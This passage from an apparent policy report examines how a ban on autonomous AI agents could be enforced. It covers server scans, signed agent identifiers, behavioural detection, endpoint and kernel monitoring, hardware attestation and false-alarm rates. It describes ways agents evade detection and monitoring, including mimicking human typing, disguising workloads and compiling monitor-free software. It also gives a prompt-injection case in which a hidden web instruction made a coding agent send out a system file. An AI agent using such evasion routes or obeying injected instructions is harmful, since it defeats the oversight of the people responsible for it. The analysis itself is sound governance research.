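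An enforcer might care more about a simpler finding in the same work, that the recordings clearly show how many tokens the model generates. A receiver near a computer might therefore reveal that the computer is running a language model. As with the electricity meter, this would not distinguish an agent from a chatbot unless the enforcer could also recover the text, as Alhalawani and colleagues did for one small model with a probe within touching distance.

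Neither method would work for monitoring a whole population. Both have a range of about a metre, so the government would need at least one receiver per computer, usually inside the home. It would also have to train its software for each combination of model and processor. On the Raspberry Pi, the first network needed about 250 recordings of each word to reach 89% accuracy on a list of 50 words. Any errors would add up across millions of homes, as in the calculation for internet traffic. These methods are more plausible against one suspect, if the law lets police monitor a home this way. But police who can get within a metre of a suspect's computer can often seize it, and they would learn much more from its disk.

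### Scans for exposed model servers

Some local models are visible to anyone on the internet. Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that receives requests from other software. By default, it accepts requests only from the same computer. Some owners change this setting to use their models from another device, and one common way of installing Ollama makes it reachable from outside automatically. Ollama has no built-in password check, so a stranger who finds such a server can list its models and often use them.

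Published counts of these servers differ widely. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for them every day for a year across all addresses in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a similar project with the scanning company Censys. For *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the newsletter insecurestack used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) cites an estimate from the security company Cyera.

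| Source | Exposed servers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,059 | Servers that answered on 13 February 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues | 152,137 | Different addresses over the year to that date |
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 | Different hosts over 293 days |
| insecurestack | More than 25,000 | One Shodan search in April 2026 |
| ThaiCERT | More than 300,000 | Cyera's estimate, reported in May 2026 |

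Much of the difference comes from counting over different periods. Of the addresses that Xu and colleagues found, half answered on five days or fewer, and about a quarter on only one. A yearly total can also count a server several times if its address changes. The daily figure is the most useful for an enforcer who wants to know how many servers are open now.

The Shodan search found 1,139 servers in September 2025 and about 22 times as many seven months later. insecurestack attributes part of this increase to improvements in Shodan but thinks the number of servers must also have grown rapidly. However, daily scans by Xu and colleagues were already finding more than 10,000 servers in September, so Shodan was missing about nine in ten. The daily number they found grew by 53% over their year of scanning.

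Many of these servers are not in homes. Xu and colleagues could find a registered name for 43% of the addresses, of which 57% belonged to cloud and hosting companies and 22% to home internet or telephone companies. SentinelLABS found a larger share on home and telephone networks, between 32% and 56% depending on how it classified them, and could not classify 16 to 19%. For the unclassified servers, an enforcer would have an address but no obvious company to ask about the owner.

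The scans miss nearly everyone who keeps Ollama's default setting. Xu and colleagues list other gaps, including servers behind firewalls, password-protected gateways or the address-sharing that most home routers use. They also checked only Ollama's usual port. Censys' *Ollama Drama* covered every port and found more than a quarter of servers on other ones. Very little is known about exposed servers on IPv6, the newer address system, because it has too many addresses to check one by one. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed a single exposed Ollama server there, but it looked mainly at routers and similar equipment, which rarely run language models.

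An open server is also weak evidence of an agent. Just over 48% of the hosts that SentinelLABS found advertise that their models can call tools, which makes them suitable for agents but doesn't show that anyone is running one. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often has only 135 million parameters, far fewer than the models that failed Couch's coding test. Strangers can use an exposed server, so its owner may have no connection to an agent that relies on it. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could run their work on such machines while the owners pay for the electricity.

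## Checks by the websites, banks and services that agents use

The main alternative to inspecting people's devices is to police agents through the services they use, which can refuse to deal with them. Chan and colleagues analysed this approach for "decentralized" deployments, in which people run agents without a company hosting the model. They proposed options for further study that aimed to make agents visible, which is easier than enforcing a ban.

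### Cloud providers and large deployments

Someone who wants to run thousands of agents will probably rent the computing power, because cloud companies' economies of scale make renting cheaper than buying. A customer that large is easy to notice, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the cloud company could ask it to prove that its agents carry identifiers or keep activity logs.

This could work against a large spam or fraud operation if the cloud company can tell whether a customer is running agents or something else, such as a chatbot. It would not affect a person running one agent on a laptop, who rents no cloud computing. In 2024, Chan and colleagues could treat this gap as fairly small. They expected hosting companies to account for a substantial share of agent activity, since only those companies offered the most capable models. That argument is weaker now that the best open-weight models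 are about three months behind the most capable models.

### What an agent identifier can prove

Many tasks require a local agent to use somebody else's service, so Chan and colleagues also suggest that services could turn away agents without an accepted identifier. An agent identifier is information attached to an agent's output that shows an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It can accompany an action such as a purchase, unlike a watermark in text. A bank, for example, might admit only agents vouched for by companies it trusts.

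The identifier can also point to an "agent card", which lists the underlying model and its test results, the agent's tools and goal, and the people responsible for it. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a regulator hears that an agent is running a financial scam. The regulator finds the identifier in the transaction records, looks up the card and asks the company operating the agent to investigate or shut it down.

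With a local agent, there is no such company to ask. The user also writes the card and could enter a false name or claim a harmless goal. Chan and colleagues write that proving where an agent came from may take cryptographic methods like those used in software attestation. On a home computer, the device would have to certify its own software.

The most developed identifier for web agents is a signed request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a draft standard for it. Meunier and Major, who work at the internet company Cloudflare and at Google, are writing the standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

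```
agent:     signature = sign(site name, key address, expiry time; private key)
           send the request with the key address and the signature

website:   fetch the public key from the key address
           check the signature against the public key
```

A successful check shows that the sender held a key published at that address. The website can then recognise the same party on later visits and admit, limit or block it. Meunier and Major caution that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. In its simplest form, the signature covers the site but not the particular request, so someone who intercepts a copy can reuse it on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

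A hobbyist could also publish a key and sign requests, then abandon the address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

Signing is also optional, so a website can't tell whether an unsigned request came from a person or from an agent whose owner left the signature out. Refusing all unsigned requests would block human visitors, since the protocol has no way to authenticate people.

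An autonomy ban would make voluntary labels even less useful, because signing a request as an agent would mean admitting to breaking the law. Identifiers would make sense only if the law licensed some agents, whose owners would then have a reason to sign. Unlicensed agents would still send unsigned requests, as human customers do, so a missing signature would not identify them.

### How many agents identify themselves

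*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 prominent agents, most of them commercial products.

| What the developers document | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No default disclosure that the user or third party is dealing with an AI | 21 |
| A stable name and a list of internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Traffic that resembles an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection | 6 |
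| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. The open-source agent Browser Use was marketed as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

Signing has spread since then. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, now signs by default, and the web infrastructure companies Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures. Lumar, which sells website analysis, still calls the practice niche on the open web. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) describes agents' declarations as a courtesy from their vendors and treats verifiable identity as an unsolved problem. The index also covers well-known products whose makers have reputations to protect. People who write their own scaffolds have less reason to declare them, and nobody has counted how many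 do.

### Catching agents that don't

A website can also try to recognise undeclared agents. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues set up test websites with various defences and sent six AI web agents to fill in a form. The defences included lists of forbidden bots, CAPTCHAs (tests meant to tell people from software), computational puzzles and Cloudflare's free tools. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could tell all six from human visitors by combining details of the network connection, the request and the browser. Tools meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot, because they left unusual combinations of these details. The human data was limited, since it came from the researchers' own machines.

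For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website for booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum, and recorded how agents and people behaved on it. They collected about 1,000 sessions from each of seven agents and a total of 546 from 56 students. Several agents pasted text into forms or filled them in directly. Those that typed left average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, far shorter than any person's, and their typing was much more regular than the students'. These agents also scrolled in jumps.

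A classifier trained on how agents type and scroll had an F1 score of 0.9994 out of 1. In a separate comparison, it detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. These results should carry over to local models fairly well, because the scaffold and browser produce the typing and scrolling, not the model.

A website could not count on the same accuracy with real customers. One version of the classifier, which also used browser details, made no mistakes, but only about 109 of its test sessions were human. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even at 0.1%, a shop with a million human visits a day would wrongly stop 1,000 of them. The students also all came from one university, and the sample may not include anyone who relies on software to type or click because of a disability.

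A harder problem is that the agents were not trying to behave like people. Wang and colleagues found that the open-source agent Skyvern waits 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, a delay set in its code. Its owner could replace this with random delays copied from a human typist. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, switched from filling in fields directly to typing when instructed to. Wang and colleagues accept that future agents may act more like humans. The current differences are therefore useful against careless users, but they probably won't last against people who have a reason to hide.

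Even a perfect detector would establish only that software was operating the browser, not whether a person was approving each click.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Platforms can also prohibit undeclared agents and go to court. Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and confine them to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The AI company Perplexity makes the Comet browser, whose assistant can shop for its user. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that Amazon could block, and Amazon said it could not tell the assistant's activity from a person's. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

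Comet is a hybrid agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August. It reasoned that the anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the user was the one accessing Amazon because the assistant is a tool, not a person. The court left that ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

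The judges stressed that they were not creating a general legal regime for agents. But their reasoning applies even more clearly to a local agent, which runs without a company's servers. A platform that objected to such an agent would have to identify which of its own customers was using it, then pursue that customer.

In a footnote to the ruling, the court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray point to an earlier case in which LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the anti-hacking law. LinkedIn later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction, after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman warns that if every website could set its own binding conditions for entry, ordinary people could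 break the law without knowing it.

The court read the law narrowly partly because Amazon's interpretation might criminalise people who simply used an AI browser. A legislature that banned AI autonomy would be choosing that result deliberately, so it would need a new statute. Platforms might not help enforce the ban, since some want agents as customers or sell agents themselves. By contrast, Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require large platforms to admit authorised agents.

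### An agent that runs an online shop

If services can't reliably recognise agents, they can ask visitors to prove that they are human. Chan and colleagues suggest this for high-risk actions, modelled on the "know-your-customer" identity checks that some industries already carry out. They warn that agents might generate fake identity documents or steal real ones. They also want people to be able to prove that they are human without revealing their identity (often called proof of personhood), but leave open how to do this.

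Suppose a person tells a local agent to run an online shop, a smaller version of the retail venture in Kolt's example. The table shows where a service could demand proof that a human is involved, whether or not services do so now.

| Step | Who could check | What they could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Compare products and prices | Websites | A CAPTCHA |
| Open an email account | Email host | Proof of a human at sign-up |
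| Open a seller's account | Marketplace | Proof of a human, and of identity |
| Connect a bank account | Bank | Proof of identity |
| Write listings and choose prices | Nobody | Nothing, as the work stays on the laptop |
| Publish the listings | Marketplace | New proof of a human for each batch |
| Answer customers | Email host or marketplace | New proof for each message |
| Pay suppliers and refund customers | Bank | New proof for each payment |
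| Keep the accounts | Nobody | Nothing |

The checks at sign-up would stop an agent that had no human behind it, such as one that had escaped its owner's control or one of a thousand fake sellers. They would do very little about this shop, because its owner is a real person with a bank account who can pass all three checks in an afternoon and then leave the agent logged in. Proof of personhood shows only that a human was present when the service asked.

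Repeated checks are more promising because they involve a person whenever the agent does something important. If the bank requires the owner to approve each payment, the agent can't spend money unsupervised, and preventing that is much of the purpose of an autonomy ban. But it is hard to choose how often to ask. Suppose the shop makes 5 payments and sends 60 messages a day, and each check takes 30 seconds. Checking every payment would take two and a half minutes a day, and checking every message would take another 30 minutes.

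```
payments only:            5 × 30 seconds            = 2.5 minutes a day
payments and messages:    (5 + 60) × 30 seconds     = 32.5 minutes a day
```

Checking payments takes the owner almost no time, but the agent still chooses the stock, sets the prices and deals with the customers. Checking every message as well would make the agent much less useful, but it would also take half an hour a day from every shopkeeper who doesn't use AI. An owner can also approve 65 requests without reading them, like Aguirre's executive clicking "go ahead".

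The agent could also get someone else to pass the checks. Fayolle and colleagues mention CAPTCHA farms, businesses that pay workers very little to solve the tests for bots. Kolt asks whether an agent may delegate part of its task to humans or other AI systems. An agent with a budget could hire a person to prove that they are human. Banks can make this difficult by tying the proof to the account holder, but an email host can't do so if it checks only that somebody is human.

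Services are much better at the other parts of enforcement. Once somebody has shown that an agent runs the shop, the bank can identify the account holder, and the bank or marketplace can freeze the business within minutes. For a local agent, this may be the most practical way to attribute its actions and stop them without entering a home. But it depends on which services take part. If one marketplace checks sellers every day and a foreign competitor never does, the agent's owner can move the shop to the competitor.

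### An agent that works only on local files

The same person might also give the agent a folder of 20,000 documents and tell it to sort them, correct them and summarize each one. The agent may then run for a week and take hundreds of thousands of actions without supervision, which is plainly autonomous. But it doesn't log in to anything or pay anyone, so no service can ask for an identifier or proof that a human is involved.

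Most work that an agent does without contacting outside services is harmless, and a government might sensibly ignore it. But an agent could also search downloaded source code for security flaws, or use a stolen customer list to write thousands of personalised fraudulent letters. Services would see only the results, when a person or another program used them, and the results might not show that an agent produced them. A ban enforced by services would in practice cover only certain unsupervised transactions. That is narrower than a ban on autonomy, although it covers many of the ways an agent can directly harm other people.

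### What these checks would cost

Chan and colleagues consider the risks serious, beginning with privacy. A few cloud companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. The companies could infer sensitive facts about the people they monitored, and attackers might steal the records if security was poor. If agents handle people's shopping, banking and correspondence, logs of the agents' activity would record these parts of their users' lives.

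Chan and colleagues also worry about pressure to use certified agents. If useful services admit only agents from approved companies, people will have to use those companies even if the companies keep excessive logs or serve some users badly, such as a person who needs an agent that works in a language with little training data. Governments or the companies themselves might influence who gets approved. If only a few companies qualify, many people will depend on the same systems, and a single failure could affect all of them. These problems would most affect the people who have the best reasons to run a model at home.

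As one remedy, they propose starting with voluntary standards and learning where identifiers help before requiring them. They would also fund open-source software that lets people add identifiers to their own agents. Independent bodies could certify these, as the nonprofit Let's Encrypt automatically gives websites free security certificates. This would keep large companies from controlling who may run an agent. But a certificate that anyone can get automatically is little evidence that the agent is safe, and a stricter certifier would become another gatekeeper.

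Another remedy is to require identifiers only where the danger is greatest, such as on scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, or to focus on businesses rather than individuals. This is probably the best of the proposals, because a laboratory that sells dangerous materials has few customers and good reasons to check each one, unlike an email host. But it would exempt most agents in homes, which an autonomy ban is supposed to cover.

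To limit abuse of the records, Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies disclose what they collect and what governments request, and that users or their representatives control access to the logs. As an alternative to turning agents away, they propose that courts and regulators consider identifiers and similar safeguards when deciding how far someone who runs their own agent is liable for harm. That would give careful owners a reason to label their agents without shutting out everyone else. It works only where running an agent is legal, because under a ban there would be no compliant owners to reward.

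## What monitoring inside the device would require

No website or bank can check an agent that only sorts files on its owner's laptop, but software on the laptop could. Monitoring by software or hardware inside the user's own device is called endpoint surveillance. A monitor could search the disk for known models, watch which programs are running, log their requests to the operating system, or stop any program the government hasn't approved. Manufacturers could also build limits into chips. Most of these methods can show at best that a computer holds or runs a language model, and showing that nobody is supervising the model would take much more intrusive monitoring.

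### What companies do on staff laptops

Employers already monitor work computers for AI agents. Microsoft's security software, Defender, can detect more than 20 kinds of local agent on company-managed computers, according to *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026). Microsoft's list of detectable products includes Claude Code, OpenClaw and Ollama Desktop.

Canale and Soulis designed their open-source program, Agent Detector, to find home-made agents as well as known products. It scans a Windows computer once an hour, and each scan takes about 0.15 seconds. It doesn't read prompts or the contents of files, and it never blocks anything. If it finds an unapproved agent, it opens a notice that the employee has to acknowledge, and the notice returns every hour while the agent remains.

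Agent Detector looks for six kinds of evidence: a program's identity, what it does while running, its network connections, installation records, settings, and traces of past use. On the test computer, Claude Code left all six. A short Python script that imitated an agent left only two: a connection to Anthropic's servers and a command shell it had opened. If the script had used a local model, there would have been no connection to Anthropic either.

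This kind of monitoring is easier for a company because it owns the laptops. It can install the monitor before handing a laptop over, withhold administrator rights from the employee, and investigate if the reports stop. Canale and Soulis write that "an endpoint detector cannot win against a determined local administrator". On a home computer, the administrator is usually the owner. They designed the program for well-meaning employees who don't know the company's policy, and excluded personal devices.

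Consent also helps, though less than it seems to. Canale and Soulis note that employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so in Europe the legal basis for such monitoring is normally the employer's interest in securing its systems. French law also requires employers to tell staff beforehand and, in firms with at least 50 employees, to consult the works council. But an employee who dislikes the monitor can still keep private matters on a personal phone. If the government required a monitor on every device, people would have no such alternative. False alarms would also do more harm under a criminal ban, since they could lead to a police investigation rather than the unnecessary notice they lead to at work.

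### Searching the disk for weights

The simplest monitor would look for model files. In VentureBeat's *Your developers are already running AI locally*, the engineer Jayachander Reddy Kandakatla advises companies to search for GGUF model files larger than 2 GB. If models are stored at 4 bits per parameter, this search would find Granite 4.2 8B, which could do Couch's small programming job. It would miss Granite 4.2 3B, which could not do the job, but the size cut-off would have to fall as small models improve.

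A monitor could identify the model in a file by computing the file's hash, a short code derived from the whole file, and comparing it with a list of hashes of known models. This is a form of client-side scanning, which governments have so far debated mainly as a way to find illegal images in private messages. An exact hash changes completely if a single weight changes, so every quantised or fine-tuned version would need its own entry.

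A fingerprint can still identify a model after some changes to its weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) samples 100 to 300 MB of a model's weights and compares the sample with a database of known models. The full download for a model with 7 billion parameters would be about 15 GB. The tool returns a probability or, in some cases, no answer. The method in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also works on stored weights without running the model. Neither method relies on the file's name, which is useful because more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face are listed without information about what they descend from.

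Heavy modification makes matching less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two existing fingerprints became clearly weaker on some fine-tuned models, although its own method still gave nearly perfect matches. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models by their internal responses to 250 fixed questions. Quantising a model to 4 bits, the precision people commonly use at home, left its similarity to the original at 0.82 to 0.85. The highest similarity between two different models was 0.81, which leaves a narrow margin for a criminal investigation.

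A disk search would find most ordinary copies of a model, because most owners have no reason to hide them. It would miss files on a drive that isn't plugged in, and it could not read an encrypted file until the owner unlocked it. A more basic problem is that owning a model would remain legal under an autonomy ban, so a match would show only that the owner has something an agent needs.

### Watching programs and the graphics chip

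A monitor that watches running programs can detect whether someone is using the model. Kandakatla recommends looking for programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp, and for anything that accepts requests on port 11434, which Ollama uses by default. Agent Detector also checks such ports and looks for programs that have loaded a known library for running models.

Canale and Soulis tested this with a stand-in for a local model server and an agent that used it. Agent Detector found the pair in all five runs. The two simple behavioural rules they tried for comparison missed it every time, because those rules check for a connection to an outside server. But the method depends on familiar names and port numbers, and someone who writes their own software may use different ones without meaning to hide.

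The load on the graphics chip is harder to disguise than a program's name. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier built to recognise when a chip is training a model. It was trained on nine measurements a second, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded while computers ran various tasks. One of the computers was a desktop with an RTX 5080, a consumer gaming GPU.

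Monitoring works much better on people who aren't trying to hide anything. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but notes that nobody had systematically tested them against evasion. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) has since addressed evasion, and concludes that an operator who accepts slower training can disguise it as inference so well that no improvement to the classifier would help.

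To enforce an autonomy ban, a monitor would have to distinguish a chatbot from an agent running the same weights on the same chip. Hours of overnight activity might suggest an agent, but the user could also have left a tool translating a long book. Chip load and a list of running programs would together show that a language model was busy, but not whether anyone had asked for each answer.

### Recording system calls

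Programs can't open a file, start another program or connect to the internet by themselves. They have to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, and each request is a system call. A monitor in the kernel can log these requests whatever the program is called. If an agent tidies a folder of photos, the log might look like this:

```
model server   opens the weights file
scaffold       connects to the model server on the same computer
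scaffold       starts a command shell
shell          opens the folder "Photos"
shell          renames IMG_0412.jpg to beach_2026.jpg
```

These entries show what changed on the computer but not the instruction behind it. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, call this the semantic gap. Their monitor records system calls and copies the messages between an agent and its model. It links the two by checking which program started which, whether an action followed a reply within a fraction of a second, and whether the same file names or commands appear in both. A second language model then checks the combined record for anything suspicious.

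In one test, a web page contained a hidden instruction that made a coding agent send a system file to a stranger's server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model detected the attack. Monitoring slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% across three programming tasks, so the slowdown would not be a serious obstacle on most computers.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested the value of each kind of evidence on a much larger scale. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some of which included attacks, with an average of about 3,500 kernel events per session. Detectors could find attacks from system calls alone but generally did better when they also had data on prompts and tool use. Each source revealed some kinds of attack that the other largely missed.

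King and colleagues ran each session in its own container, an isolated part of the computer, so every event in a log belonged to one known agent. On a home computer, a monitor would first have to separate the agent's events from those of the browser, the backup program and everything else. King and colleagues leave to future work agents in desktop applications and agents already running when monitoring starts. They compared harmful agents only with harmless ones, so the results don't show whether system calls can distinguish an agent from a person using a tool.

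A permanent national monitor would also have to limit what it recorded. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) explains that some tools can log every system call because they run only for short periods, such as while someone investigates a fault. Systems that build a long-term history have to record less.

### Telling an agent from an assistant

Suppose three people use the same local model to tidy their photos. One asks a chat assistant for advice and renames the files by hand. Another uses an assistant that proposes each command and waits for approval. The third gives an agent the folder and leaves it to work unattended.

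| Evidence on the computer | Chat assistant | Assistant that asks first | Unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights on the disk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graphics chip running the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI software starts a command shell | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model's output contains commands to run | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Person approves each command | Not applicable | Yes | No |

The assistant that asks first and the unsupervised agent differ only in the last row. To fill in that row, a monitor would need to record tool calls and approvals, and probably keyboard and mouse input, since software can also click the approval button. It would also need the prompts to determine whether the user had requested a bounded task or set an open-ended goal.

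Software that reads most of this already exists. Microsoft describes a feature of Defender that checks the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each response afterwards. It looks for malicious instructions, but an enforcer would need to check the same places. Defender relies on hooks, which are points where an agent's own code lets outside software inspect it. Microsoft lists Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI as the supported agents, and its *Configure AI agent runtime protection* requires an agent to have its own hooks framework. The ten-line loop that turns a model into an agent has no hooks unless its author adds them.

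Shteinberg also mentions that Defender can detect "auto-approve" settings, which let an agent act without asking. This is probably the most direct sign of autonomy in any existing product. But it shows only what the user has allowed, and someone may turn the setting on and still watch every step. A home-made scaffold with no approval step has no such setting for Defender to detect.

AgentSight works without the agent's cooperation by copying messages from the functions that encrypt them for the internet. But a local scaffold and model can exchange text without encryption, or run as parts of one program. A monitor would then have to read the computer's memory, or every program that runs models would have to report its prompts. Much of this software is open source, so people could compile versions without the reporting.

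The monitor would also have to read the prompts of people who obey the ban, because it can't identify lawful conversations without reading them. That would defeat the purpose of running a model locally for people, such as some lawyers, who do so to keep their work confidential.

### Allowing only approved software

A government could avoid having to recognise agents by permitting only software on an approved list. To check that a computer complied, it could use attestation, in which the device's hardware provides cryptographic proof of what software is running. A security chip can build up this proof as the computer starts.

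```
register = 0
before each program starts:
    register = hash(register, hash(program))
when someone asks for proof:
    send the register and the asker's random number,
    signed with a key kept inside the security chip
```

Someone who knows the approved programs can calculate what the register should contain. If the owner has changed a program or started an extra one, the value will differ. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old proof.

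Attestation can identify the software but doesn't show what a person does with it. If the approved list includes the programming language Python, the owner can run any Python script, including an agent. Canale and Soulis found that the Windows records of a short-lived agent showed only that Python had run, even when viewed with administrator rights. An effective list would have to exclude Python and similar software, or require approval for every script. Children learning to program, scientists analysing data and people automating a spreadsheet would need permission. Phones come closer to this model, since many run mostly software from an official app store, but people expect to be able to write and run their own programs on a PC.

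Attestation also works only if somebody asks for the proof. A bank could refuse to deal with a computer that didn't provide it, which would strengthen the checks that services can make. But an agent that only sorts local files never contacts such a service, so stopping it would require the hardware to block all unapproved software from starting.

The security chip might not be secure enough. Aarne and Petrie warn that manufacturers usually design commercial security features for lower stakes than an international agreement and rush to release them. A home agent also needs only one chip, and Aarne and Petrie note that breaking rules on training would require compromising many chips, whereas a few would be enough to break rules on how people use a finished model.

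### A limit that NVIDIA tried to build in

A chip could restrict certain calculations directly. NVIDIA tried this in February 2021, when people were buying gaming GPUs to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant repeating a particular calculation as fast as possible to earn coins. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that software for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and halve its speed. The company also launched a separate line of chips for miners.

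NVIDIA said that a "secure handshake" between the driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* was sceptical, because miners who defeated just one version of the driver could use it on every card. News headlines such as *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* soon followed. In March, NVIDIA accidentally published a test driver that left the limit off in some configurations.

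The company brought the limit back on new RTX 3060 cards in May, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports. A year later, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed, and in September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining. The limit therefore made some cards less attractive to miners for a while. It never applied to cards people already owned; NVIDIA told PCMag that it was "not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold", according to Notebookcheck.

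NVIDIA had an easier problem than an enforcer of an autonomy ban would have. Ethereum mining used a distinctive calculation that games didn't need, whereas agents and chatbots run the same calculations. Halving the mining speed also halved miners' income, but an agent that works overnight can tolerate a delay. At half of its 53 tokens per second, Couch's laptop could still write about 760,000 tokens in eight hours. A limit low enough to make agents useless would also make the model too slow to be a useful tool.

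Another proposal is to meter a chip's calculations. Ansari describes a design in which 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would run down an allowance as the chip worked. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. But a meter counts operations without identifying their purpose, and an allowance large enough for games and video editing would probably leave plenty for an agent. Chips already contain performance counters that governments could adapt more cheaply, but Ansari considers these the weakest option because manufacturers designed them to find faults and the chip's firmware can access them.

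No working prototype of such a meter exists for AI chips. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the meter, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The estimate is for the data-centre chips that treaty plans focus on, not the consumer chips that they mostly exempt.

### How many alarms would be false

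Even a very accurate monitor would produce many false alarms if it ran on every computer in a country. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of 100 million devices run a banned agent, and that a monitor detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

```
true alarms:     10,000 × 99%         = 9,900
false alarms:    99,990,000 × 0.1%    ≈ 100,000
share of alarms
that are correct:  9,900 / 109,890    ≈ 9%
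```

About ten innocent owners would come under suspicion for each guilty one. Investigators could examine the devices behind all 110,000 alarms. At two hours per device, this would take about 220,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 120 people. The greater burden would fall on the 100,000 innocent people whose computers they examined.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how many people break the ban. With a million violators, there would be 990,000 true alarms and 99,000 false ones, so 91% would be correct. The monitor would then be fairly trustworthy, but the courts would have nearly a million cases.

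It also matters whether 0.1% is the error rate for a year or for a single scan. If the monitor made random mistakes at that rate every day, the chance that it would flag a given innocent owner at least once in a year would be

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%,

or about 31 million people. Real mistakes are less random and tend to affect the same people repeatedly. An early version of Agent Detector flagged an ordinary programming script because it had inherited a setting that sends AI requests through a company's own server. Any developer with that setting could have triggered the alarm again and again.

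Existing tests can't show that a monitor would be as accurate as the example assumes. Agent Detector raised no false alarms on nine harmless workloads, but with so few tests the true rate could be as high as a third. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after seeing earlier results on the same tests. To establish a rate below 0.1% with reasonable confidence, researchers would need to test about 3,000 varied computers without a false alarm.

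Detection might be less of a problem for agents that run for a long time. When Canale and Soulis scanned an agent that connected to its model only intermittently, 15 of 40 scans at random moments found it. If hourly scans were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of finding it at least once in eight hours would be

1 − (25/40)⁸ ≈ 98%.

An agent that finished its work between two scans would escape detection. Continuous monitoring could catch it but would record much more about everyone.

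A bigger difficulty is that an autonomy ban would permit some agents that a company would want flagged. For a company, flagging any unapproved agent is correct, however closely the employee supervises it. Under the ban, an assistant that waits for its user's approval would be legal, so flagging it would be a false alarm. If 1% of the 100 million devices ran such assistants and the monitor couldn't distinguish them from unsupervised agents, they would add a million false alarms to the 100,000 in the example. The monitor could avoid most of these only by reading the prompts and approvals.

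### Old devices, open operating systems and imports

All these calculations assume that every device has a monitor. A government could deliver one to many existing computers through a software update, but only if their manufacturers still supported them and their owners accepted the update. Limits built into hardware would spread much more slowly, as owners replaced their devices. If owners replaced 15% of the remaining old devices each year, 44% (0.85⁵) would still be in use after five years and about 20% after ten. People who wanted to run agents would have a good reason to keep their old devices.

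Open operating systems are harder to cover. Anyone can change the source code of Linux, so an owner could compile a version without the monitor. Canale and Soulis think their approach would carry over to Linux and macOS, although Linux keeps a weaker record of past activity. Their approach would help with cooperative users, but to cover everyone else, the law would have to require computers to reject any operating system the government hadn't approved. This would restrict the many people who use Linux for ordinary work.

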